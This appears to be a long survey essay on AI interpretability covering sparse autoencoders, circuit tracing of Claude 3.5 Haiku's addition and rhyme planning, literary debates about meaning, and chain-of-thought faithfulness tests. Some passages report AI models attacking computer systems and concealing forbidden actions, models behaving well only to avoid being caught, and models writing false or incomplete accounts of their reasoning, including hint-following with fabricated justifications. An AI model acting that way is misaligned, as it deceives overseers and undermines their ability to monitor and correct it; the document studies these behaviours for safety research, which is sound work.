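Usefulness in a real task is a tougher standard, because a feature that helps must have captured something relevant to the task. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, applied this standard to detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including types of request that the training examples did not cover. It compared SAE features with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests.

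The probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even in the new types of request. No single autoencoder feature could do this. A combination of about 20 features fitted the training examples but did clearly worse than the probe on the new types. The team then trained a probe on the rebuilt activations, x̂, instead of the original ones, and it also did worse, so the features were missing some of the information about harmful intent. The team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as one tool among others.

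This was only one task, and its labelled examples suited a probe. A probe can only detect what somebody has thought to label, whereas an autoencoder may find features nobody was looking for. That advantage is hard to measure, and it doesn't help if the features' names are unreliable.

The evidence on steering is more evenly balanced. AxBench, a steering benchmark, has the claim "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders" in its title, and a paper written in reply has the opposite claim in its own.

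### Concepts that have no word

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. If so, existing words can only approximate a machine's concepts, and a researcher who insists on using them will overlook the mismatch. The paper therefore rejects the assumption made so far, that a feature has a correct English name and the only difficulty is finding it. It proposes inventing new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach to machines. A useful new word has to be general enough to apply in many situations and specific enough to have a precise meaning.

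In one demonstration, a language model was taught a new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes its answers more varied. Learning such words seems harder for people than for the model, which learned them through training. A person has to work out what a new word means from examples, which is how people already name features.

People may still be able to describe a concept that has no word. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a neuron that tracks a feeling of righteousness when a bargain works out better than the expensive alternative. English has no word for this feeling, but the description is clear. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on his work, calls neurons "compound words in German". Hewitt and co-authors' worry applies more strongly to concepts that people can't describe even with a phrase, and nobody knows how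 common those are. Researchers would tend to list them as uninterpretable or give them a name that fits the top 20 examples.

### The case against complete reverse engineering

For many researchers, naming features was a step towards explaining every part of a model and how the parts combine to produce its behaviour. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* explains that a large enough catalogue of features would then have to describe everything important in the model's computation. Catalogues so far have been incomplete. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's features accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations they were trained to rebuild, so up to about a third was missing. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes a warning from Chris Olah, one of the best-known researchers in the field, that a large part of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

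Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). In their view, a large network is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and its behaviour comes from too many small interactions for anyone to explain it part by part. An explanation that a person could understand would have to be vastly smaller than the model, so it would leave out nearly everything. They also point to a long series of methods that raised high hopes and then disappointed. They would start with patterns of activity across the whole network, as a meteorologist studies storms without tracking molecules.

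The argument from size is weaker than it first appears. The network that adds modulo 113 has more than 200,000 weights, but Nanda and colleagues' formulas for it fit on a page because addition has a short rule. There is presumably no short rule for writing about any subject in any style, so a complete account of a language model would have to be enormous. Still, people can use an enormous reference work if they can understand one entry without reading the rest. In Zerilli's terms, the account could be intelligible without being fathomable. The harder question is whether a model's parts are independent enough to be described in separate entries.

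On 1 December 2025, DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year it had given up ambitious reverse engineering for what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Neel Nanda, who worked out the addition network, leads the team. It now picks problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI and that its skills give it an advantage in solving, and it measures progress by results. Under this approach, a researcher can use a linear probe that works without having to explain why it works. *The Story So Far* lists other tools that became popular as confidence in autoencoders fell, including features for emotions and models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

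Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, responded the same month with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares understanding a network's mechanism to fixing a program with a debugger, which lets a programmer stop the program and look inside rather than print a few values and guess from those. He thinks understanding matters most when different explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for example when a model may be behaving well only to avoid being caught. He also thinks the field has made steady progress towards simpler circuits that match the network more rigorously, including his team's work on models trained with most of their weights set to zero.

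A pragmatic team quickly learns whether its method works on its chosen task, but success there may not carry over to a model that behaves differently when it matters. Gao's approach is designed for that case, but it remains untested because nobody has yet produced a complete account of a large language model.

### The claim that neurons were legible all along

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that challenges the reason for using sparse autoencoders. He had co-written the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous and led OpenAI's attempt to name the neurons of GPT-2 XL. He now thinks he and others misread the evidence.

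When he looked again at the images that activate the cat-and-car neuron, he saw within seconds that they all contain a V shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes suppress it. In a revision of 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

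"V shape" is a better name than "cats and cars" because it makes predictions that could easily be wrong. For example, it implies that a pool table should activate the neuron, which nobody would have guessed from the old name. Still, researchers have given the same neuron two plausible names in six years, both by looking at images that activate it.

Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalization. A neuron first learns to detect one thing during training, then begins responding to related things. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another seemed to respond to an arbitrary mixture of "pr", encoded web addresses and Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also revealed a link to "pr". On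 this view, neurons often seem polysemantic only because nobody has explained them yet.

His audits produce much higher numbers than the one from 2023:

| Model | What the researchers examined | Test for a neuron | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | About 307,000 neurons | GPT-4's explanation captures over half of the variation | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
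| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles, in a preliminary audit | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

A pole is the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activation. Of the remaining poles in Qwen3-32B, a large open model, about 7% had two related functions and 2% to 4% were still unexplained.

*I Can See Everything* points out that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The GPT-2 XL recount reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* covers the same model as the 2023 count, and a random sample of 500 is accurate to about four percentage points, so neither a change of model nor chance explains the difference. But the test changed, and a neuron can have "one main meaning" while still responding to many things that a short explanation would not predict, as the "iy" neuron does to "do it yourself".

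Nanda made this objection too. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, and said that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The problem is real, because an imaginative observer can find a common theme in almost any set of pictures. Researchers could settle the matter by counting how often the new names predict activations on inputs that weren't used to choose them.

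*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a follow-up post by Goodfire, which found that automated explanations of neurons do predict their behaviour. Goodfire's post also reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token, raises the loss by only 2.9%. Most weak activations therefore seem to matter little, which would justify naming neurons by their strong activations alone. However, an average over ordinary text can hide important exceptions. testingthewaters recalls that people took up this research to explain and anticipate surprising behaviour in unexpected situations, which ordinary text is least likely to contain.

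Nanda's other objection is that even correct names for single neurons would miss what the neurons do in combination. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a list of single meanings explains none of them. Similarly, knowing what each transistor in the MOS 6502 does would not by itself explain how the chip adds. Researchers have started to connect features into attribution graphs, which trace how some features influence others on the way to an output, but names are only a starting point for this work.

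Cammarata expects this to get easier as the work proceeds. He compares a network to a crossword, in which each solved word limits what its neighbours can be. For the same reason, he thinks it may be easier to understand the whole network than to isolate a vague concept like "deception", since the behaviour people call deception probably has many smaller parts. He calls the idea that this might be most of what researchers need "highly speculative".

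Seven weeks after the essay, on 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team confirmed that it was moving away from its longtime main goal of fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction. The shift had taken place over the previous year, so it was not a response to Cammarata's essay.

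Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgency than with proof that complete reverse engineering is impossible. Claude and other AI models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to find out why. The company also worries that models increasingly solve problems without putting their reasoning into words, which makes misbehaviour harder to catch by reading what they write. Someone investigating such behaviour needs to know what caused a particular action and usually can't wait for an explanation of the whole network.

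## A sum and a rhyme traced inside a language model

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for explaining a single output of a language model without explaining the whole network. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model that the company had released five months earlier. Each trace produces a diagram of how features influence one another between the prompt and one output token. Two of the prompts were the sum 36 + 59 and the first line of a rhyming couplet. Everyone agrees on what "95" means as an answer to the sum, so the difficulty is in the tracing. With the couplet, readers could disagree about the meaning even if the trace were perfect.

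### From a prompt to a diagram

A transformer alternates attention steps with blocks of neurons that process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, a transcoder, to do this processing with features instead of neurons. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts a block's output from its input, so it can replace the block. In their cross-layer version, a feature that reads the activations in layer 3 can contribute to the predicted outputs of layer 3 and every later layer. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token.

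Substituting the transcoder for all the blocks gives a replacement model, a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested copies of a small 18-layer model on tokens that the original predicted correctly but without great confidence. The best copy predicted the same token half the time.

To study one prompt, the researchers therefore correct the copy. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each block's real output and the transcoder's prediction, and add it back as an "error". They also take the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between which tokens, from the original run and hold them fixed. These corrections guarantee that the copy gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is no evidence that the features are the right ones.

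With attention fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The total input to a feature is the sum of these influences. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature promoting "Austin" receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a Texas feature, 2 × 1.5 = 3 from a feature for naming capitals, and 1 from the error. Its total input is 6, and the sixth that comes from the error is unexplained. An attribution graph shows all such influences for one prompt, from the input tokens to the output.

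Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A pruning program keeps the features and connections that most affect the output. It typically removes nine tenths of the features, and the remaining graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. That can still leave hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers manually group features that play the same role. In a prompt about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The model was completing an acronym, so only the initial D mattered, and the researchers treated the three features as one. None of the automatic grouping methods they tried was good enough, so the finished diagram depends partly on a person's judgement of what matters in the prompt.

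The last step is to check the diagram against the original model by turning groups of features up or down. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model first identifies the state and then its capital. The diagram also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut as well.

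The researchers chose the names and groups before measuring these effects, which makes the checks more convincing. But some of the agreement is automatic, because the procedure holds the earlier layers at values that the graph already implies. Changes in the model's output don't have this problem, so Lindsey and colleagues regard them as the best evidence.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the approximate size of the sum and its last digit at the same time. In one path, features for numbers of roughly the right size lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 lead to a feature for adding such numbers, which leads to features for sums ending in 5. Neither path is enough alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

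The feature for adding 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model needs such an intermediate step because each feature adds a number that depends on the first input to a number that depends on the second, and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a single feature had to detect every sum equal to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for these two sums are made from the same four numbers as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so both pairs of totals add up to the same amount. If the first two totals pass the threshold, at least one of the others must pass it too, and the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

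Ameisen and colleagues also plotted each feature's activation for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they didn't have to guess its name from a few examples. Before they had these plots, they had mistaken the 6 + 9 feature for one about sums ending in 5, based on text that activated it. Most topics have no complete list of inputs, so a mistake like this could easily go uncorrected.

They then pushed groups of features to the opposite of their normal activation:

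| Features reversed | Answer to 36 + 59 |
|---|---|
| A number ends in 6 | 98 |
| A number ends in 9 | 91 |
| Add 6 and 9 | Spread over a range of about 5 |
| The sum ends in 95 | Spread over a wider range |

In the first two rows, the tens digit stayed the same while the last digit changed, as it should if the paths are separate. Adding the only remaining last digit to itself would explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but then the second row should be 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

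A better test came from a citation of a scientific paper, which contained no plus sign. The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960 and volume 36 in 1995, so the model can predict the year of publication by adding 36 to 1959. The 6 + 9 feature was active at that point. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The name "adds 6 and 9" therefore also fits the feature in a text where addition isn't obvious.

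The two paths are only one description of how language models add. In separate research, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent numbers partly on circles, like the small network that added by rotation. Ameisen and colleagues mention this work and think their own features are rougher and finer versions of the same method, though some of the features don't fit the circles.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same two paths as before. They attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people wrote but learned to add by whatever method reduced its errors.

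The explanation justifies the answer well but wrongly describes how the model reached it. Anyone can follow it and confirm that 95 is right, which a graph of features would not help most people do. The wrong description matters to someone who wants to know which sums the model is likely to get wrong, though not to someone who only wants to check this one.

### What the graphs leave out

The addition graph was one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful examples reveal only a small fraction of the mechanism. We therefore can't use the published cases to estimate how often the model adds, plans or reasons in the way the researchers describe, only to show that it sometimes does.

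A large part of the model's activity remains unexplained. The best Haiku transcoder had a normalised error of 21.7%, and in some graphs the errors hide everything of interest. For example, the model refused a request for password-stealing software that someone had disguised by scrambling its letters. Almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was error, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful.

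Holding attention fixed causes a different problem. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, a language model can predict "Sally" by attending to the word that followed the first "Aunt". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. Similarly, when the model has to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph connects the answer "B" to the option labelled B but doesn't show how the model selected 1945. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation makes some graphs essentially useless.

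The graphs also normally show only active features, although inactive ones can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer a question are on by default, and features for familiar people or facts switch them off. If the model makes something up about a half-familiar name, it may be because the "can't answer" features were inactive when they should have been active.

The corrected copy may produce the right output by a different mechanism from the original. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by making the same changes in both. One layer later the effects were fairly similar (0.8 on a scale where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew quickly over further layers. Their tests of particular diagrams were also lenient, since they usually changed several features at once and chose the layers where the effect was largest. The diagrams are probably right about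 the main steps in cases like the sum, but trusting them on the details would be unwise.

A sensible way to test the method is to apply it to a mechanism researchers already know. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this with GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Given a sentence that says a war lasted from the year 1711 to 17 and breaks off there, the model should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found neurons in GPT-2 Small that promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained a transcoder with about 590,000 features and examined those with the most influence on the answer.

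Many of the features concerned large numbers or later dates, and Goodfire found them without the laborious experiments of the original study. But they matched the known mechanism only loosely. The feature with the most influence on the answer 18 mainly promoted years above 60, whatever the starting year, so it would support 62 even after 1790. Another worked only for a starting year of 11. One fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones and also responded to pairs of opposites such as "pros and cons".

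A feature that promotes large numbers regardless of the starting year doesn't compare anything. Goodfire suggests that the comparison may only emerge when many such features act together. Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt and thinks that combining many prompts might give a clearer picture. It also did not switch any features off to test their effects. So the replication showed that the method finds features related to the right subject, but it did not really recover the known mechanism.

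Later work has mostly made tracing easier and extended it to other systems. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program, lets researchers make, view and test graphs for models that already have transcoders, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) helps them train new cross-layer transcoders. *Tracing attention computation through feature interactions*, a follow-up cited by *CLT-Forge*, addresses the original method's omission of attention. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group features with less manual work. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that takes images as well as text, though it still holds attention fixed and relies on human experts to work out the final circuit.

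*DifFRACT* (2026) extends tracing to image generators. Changing features chosen from the graphs corrected a generator's habitual colours more often, and spoiled the picture less often, than changing features chosen because they were active together. In one generator, however, changing the features chosen from the graphs still destroyed the object in a third of cases.

### The rabbit at the end of the line

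For the couplet, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Since it produces one token at a time, it could have written most of the line without planning the ending, then chosen a final word that rhymed and made sense. The researchers expected to find this.

The important features were active on the line break between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then influenced the choice of the last word, seven words later.

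These features also influenced earlier words in the line. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". They also turned down "rabbit" and "habit" and turned up a feature for "green" at various points in the text, but this changed the last word only when they did it at the line break.

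In a further test, Lindsey and colleagues added the "rabbit" or the "green" feature at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. After a line about the silver moon's gentle light, for example, the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line makes sense and suits the scene but no longer rhymes, so the added feature evidently overrode the rhyme that would normally have determined the last word.

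One of the published "rabbit" lines ends with "hare". This suggests the feature represents the animal at least as much as the word, but a single line is weak evidence.

Calling this a plan seems reasonable if "plan" means only that the model represents a later word in advance and that changing the representation changes what it writes. A plan in this sense doesn't require the model to be aware of it. Lindsey and colleagues found features representing a later word in advance in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder lacked features for the endings of the other poems or the model doesn't always plan.

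Researchers have since looked for the same thing in models whose weights are public:

- *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that all the models it tested switched to a new rhyme if researchers changed the activations on the last word of the first line. Only some did so when the change was at the line break, where it also had a weaker effect, perhaps because later tokens could still get information directly from the last word.
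- *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on another 200. The probes could predict the rhyme word from activations at the line break, and this ability emerged in larger models. A probe can find information that the model never uses, however, so this result needs the support of interventions.
- *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) turned up the features for a different rhyme in Qwen-3 models. The larger ones, with 8 to 14 billion weights, changed the final word to fit.

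The Qwen-3 study also tested whether the words before the ending prepare for it. The researchers took the words that a model had written when steered toward the new rhyme and gave them to a model with its normal features. That model produced a word with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, though it should usually have produced the new ending if the earlier words had led up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* therefore finds planning of the last word, but no strong planning of the words leading up to it. The "like a" in the rabbit couplet may be a kind of preparation that other models rarely make.

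### What the trace tells a reader

The trace gives a good explanation for the comparison in the couplet's second line: the line had to end with "rabbit", and a comparison was a way to get there. People often suspect that human poets choose the rhyme first and then fill in the rest, but they can rarely test it. Here, when the researchers removed the rhyme word, the rest of the line changed.

The trace leaves other questions about the line open, including how to interpret it. Taken literally, the line compares a man's hunger to an animal, but most readers will read it as "he was as hungry as a starving rabbit". Some may think "he" is a rabbit, because he wants a carrot so badly. Some will find the exaggeration funny and others clumsy. The "rabbit" feature fits all of these readings equally well.

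A more detailed trace might reveal a feature for "he is an animal" or "this is a joke". If a text's meaning is what the writer had in mind, such a feature could be important evidence of it, provided that a model can have something in mind. If the meaning is what competent readers can find in the words, the feature is irrelevant. Literary critics argued about what determines a text's meaning long before language models existed.

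### Words without an author

The best-known argument that meaning requires an author comes from Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels's 1982 essay "Against Theory". They imagine a walker who finds a stanza of a Wordsworth poem written in the sand. A wave then washes up and leaves the second stanza behind as it retreats. The walker may suppose that somebody is responsible, perhaps a ghost or the sea itself, and go on reading. But if the walker decides that the marks are an accident, Knapp and Michaels think the marks turn out to be only shapes that resemble words. *What if?*, a critic's reply to Michaels, notes that he has repeated the underlying claim in almost everything he has written since. Michaels holds that anyone who reads anything is dealing with an author's intention.

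On this view, the carrot couplet isn't language unless somebody intended it. Underwood (2023), in *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*, distinguishes this from the position of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known 2021 critique of language models. That paper treats meaning and intention as two things and says that words need intention behind them, while Knapp and Michaels deny that the two can be separated.

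The traced planning is some evidence that the model's couplet, unlike the wave's stanza, was not an accident. Nothing in the sea represents the stanza's last word before the water reaches it, but the model represented "rabbit" before reaching the end of its line, and the line depended on it. In the philosophical debate about beliefs and desires, that representation is the kind of real internal state that Fodor required, as well as a pattern that helps with prediction.

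But Knapp and Michaels require an intention to *mean* something, and a plan to end a line with a certain word is not that kind of intention. A calligrapher who can't read Arabic may plan every stroke of an Arabic sentence without meaning anything by it. The trace would be strong evidence of an intention to mean something only if it revealed something like an aim to tell the reader about a hungry man, and Lindsey and colleagues report no such aim. Knapp and Michaels could also find an intention in the person who uses the model's output. If a woman asks the model for a couplet and copies it into a birthday card for her brother, she means something by it, however the model produced it.

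In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns the world outside language. They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. It copes with small talk, but when the islander writes that a bear is attacking, that she has some sticks, and that she needs advice, it has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller think its earlier replies only seemed meaningful because the islander supplied the meaning.

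The traced plan would not count against Bender and Koller. Their octopus, if it had intercepted enough poetry, could learn that lines ending in "grab it" go with lines ending in "rabbit", and could prepare the second word early without ever encountering a rabbit. A somewhat better objection comes from another trace, in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups that the three graphs shared, 20 were active in all three languages, so the model's representation of smallness is not tied to one string of letters. Bender and Koller could still reply that the model has only learned from text, in three languages instead of one.

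Evidence that connects features to things outside text would be more relevant. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to photographs of the bridge as well as to words about it, so models that take in images have at least some of the connection to the world that the octopus lacked. The bear is also now a poor test, because a current chatbot could give useful advice about using sticks against a bear. The remaining objection is that if meaning is defined as requiring an intention to communicate, useful advice does not prove that the chatbot has one.

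Other scholars think that readers and the shared language supply all the meaning a text needs. Underwood argues that language models vindicate twentieth-century linguists, critics and anthropologists who regarded meaning as social. *Do LLMs normalise or idealise?*, another scholar's notes on a discussion of Ryan Heuser's work, reports that Heuser rejects both Knapp and Michaels's argument and the stochastic parrots argument. He considers the concern with authors' intentions outdated, since literary critics have long called judging a text by them the intentional fallacy. The externalism that Cappelen and Dever apply to credit scores also supports this view. "Rabbit" refers to rabbits because of how English speakers use the word, and the model's output is in English.

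Suppose two models wrote the same couplet, but one planned "rabbit" in advance while the other chose it at the last moment. If meaning comes from readers and the language, both couplets mean the same thing, and the trace is not evidence about meaning. This seems right for what the words mean, but less convincing for what somebody meant *by* writing them, which is closer to what Knapp and Michaels have in mind. Part of the dispute may come from using "meaning" in both senses.

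Many readers do care where a text came from. In *Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses*, Perlow reports that his poet friends now admit that language models can write poems but insist that these poems lack something true poetry has, such as style, emotion or creativity. In *What is an Artifice?*, Grimwood (2025) describes a long, patient rebuttal of a theory about the pyramids that somebody posted on social media. Another user congratulated the writer on a good use of AI, and the writer insisted that the post was simply well researched. Grimwood is less interested in who was right than in how suspicion had replaced reading. His example is awkward for Knapp and Michaels because it implies that readers often can't tell whether they are looking at language. They could accept this, since the walker on the beach can't tell either. But it would be odd if the soundness of the rebuttal's points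 about the pyramids depended on whether it was language.

Dobson (2023), in *On reading and interpreting black box deep neural networks*, separates explanation from interpretation much as Broniatowski does, except that Dobson's interpreter asks what the ambiguities found in the process might mean. A system that reports 80% confidence in its answer gives a kind of explanation, but this makes neither the system nor its answer interpretable. Dobson nevertheless wants critics to look inside the model. He regards transformers as instruments that interpret the material they process, so he thinks anyone who reads their output should also examine what they did to that material. He therefore favours methods that give access to the data, parameters and transformations.

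By that standard, the traced plan would count as evidence, though for a reading of the model and the couplet together. A critic could use it to argue that the couplet's imagery serves its rhyme. The critic would also have to question the diagram, because people named its features and decided which to group together.

In *Computational hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) go further in treating AI output as culture. They argue that meaning depends on context, that several readings can be valid at once, and that readings naturally conflict. In their view, meaning emerges when a reader's background meets the text, rather than being fixed in the text, and the two can connect in so many ways that no computation could produce a definitive reading. They assert this last point without the kind of proof that Adolfi and colleagues gave for circuits. They say that AI systems "do" interpretation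 in a sense, but warn against crediting them with human-like intentions.

For Kommers and colleagues, the trace could be part of the context in which someone reads the couplet. A reader who knows that "rabbit" came first may well see the line differently, as they might a poem after looking at the poet's drafts. The trace would not show which reading is correct, and describing the plan as the model's intention would be the mistake they warn against. They want evaluations of AI systems to include people, to measure the context as well as the output, and to be repeated over time. To find out what the couplet means, they would have to show it to different readers and ask them what it means to them.

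## Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out a line of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text seems to show both how the model reached its answer and what the answer means, because it is part of the process that produces the answer and is written in ordinary language.

Written reasoning is part of the process that produces the answer, because whatever a language model writes becomes part of its input. Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24 and first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68. It then only has to add those two numbers to get 408. If somebody changed the 340 to 350 before the model continued, it would probably answer 418. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of its addition could not have affected its answer, because the model wrote the account after the answer.

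The written reasoning also gives, in order and in English, what look like the model's reasons for answering 408. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls such readable reasoning a unique opportunity for safety, since many of the risks of advanced AI agents come from their opacity. The paper also warns that this opportunity may be fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

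A step in a model's written reasoning can be correct and convincing without having affected the answer, and something that did affect the answer can be missing. For example, a model that writes out its working for 17 × 24 might have memorised the product in training, and would have answered 408 whatever it wrote. The working would then justify the answer without accurately recording how the model got it, and a reader couldn't tell this from the text alone.

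### Planting a hint

The best-known test is to plant a hint in a question and check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges it. The test goes back to a 2023 paper by Turpin and co-authors. As Zaman and Srivastava describe it in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option from the one the model chose. The hint may be a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", a label in XML (a format for marking up data), or a visual mark next to the supposedly correct option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the researchers infer that it used the hint and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

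If a model switches to the hinted answer when a hint is added, it is reasonable to infer that the hint caused the switch, because the rest of the question is the same. But a model that was already unsure may change its answer after almost any change to the prompt, and with four options, a random switch would land on the hinted one a third of the time. The inference is therefore safest when many answers switch to the hinted option.

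In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran this kind of test on two models that write long reasoning, the company's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), Claude mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of the cases in which it had used it, and R1 in 39%. In most cases, then, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned that the hint had changed the answer.

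The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers instead of mentioning the hints. This is worse for a reader than an omission, because the text now contains an argument for something untrue. A reader who knows the subject well enough could still catch some of these cases by checking the argument against the facts, which requires no knowledge of how the model works.

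### Influence without mention

Zaman and Srivastava, who presented their paper at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, object to calling a model's written reasoning unfaithful just because it leaves out a hint, though they do not deny that models do this. A model's calculation is spread over many layers and units, so any account of it in sentences has to leave things out, but what the account includes can still be right.

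They first repeated the hint test on three small open models, and by the usual criterion the reasoning was unfaithful in about 80% or more of the switched answers. In two larger models, the lowest figure was 65%. The most extreme case was the version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights. Given 2,376 science questions with an XML hint, it switched to the hinted answer on 2,282 and acknowledged the hint in 10.

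They then gave the reasoning that had failed this test two more chances. In one test they replaced the whole text with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had contributed to it. In the other they used further training to make the model unlearn a single step of the reasoning, then checked whether the answer it gives without writing anything had changed. These are the results for the same science questions with the professor's opinion as the hint:

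| Model | Reasoning passed the three-dots test | Reasoning passed the unlearning test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4 billion weights) | 531 of 1,181 (45%) | 239 of 711 (34%) |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | 61 of 158 (39%) | 54 of 83 (65%) |
| Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | 44 of 78 (56%) | 25 of 28 (89%) |

The totals differ because some texts were empty and because the unlearning test only works if the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning.

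So a large share of the reasoning that never acknowledged the hint was still connected to the answer. The results vary a great deal, however, and on a set of yes-or-no questions, Gemma's reasoning failed both tests in all 83 cases. The unlearning test is also lenient because one successful step is enough to pass. The extra training changed up to about 7% of the answers to other questions, so a long text has several chances to pass by accident. The test covers only cases where the model reaches the same answer without written reasoning, so a pass suggests that the model relies on the knowledge in the step, whether or not it needed to write the step down.

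Zaman and Srivastava also ran each model 128 times on each question and estimated the probability that at least one of several runs would acknowledge the hint. With 16 runs, this probability was close to 90% for Gemma when the hint was the professor's opinion, but it stayed low for the XML hint. They conclude that acknowledgements are often missing because the written reasoning is incomplete, since extra runs would not produce them if there were nothing to acknowledge.

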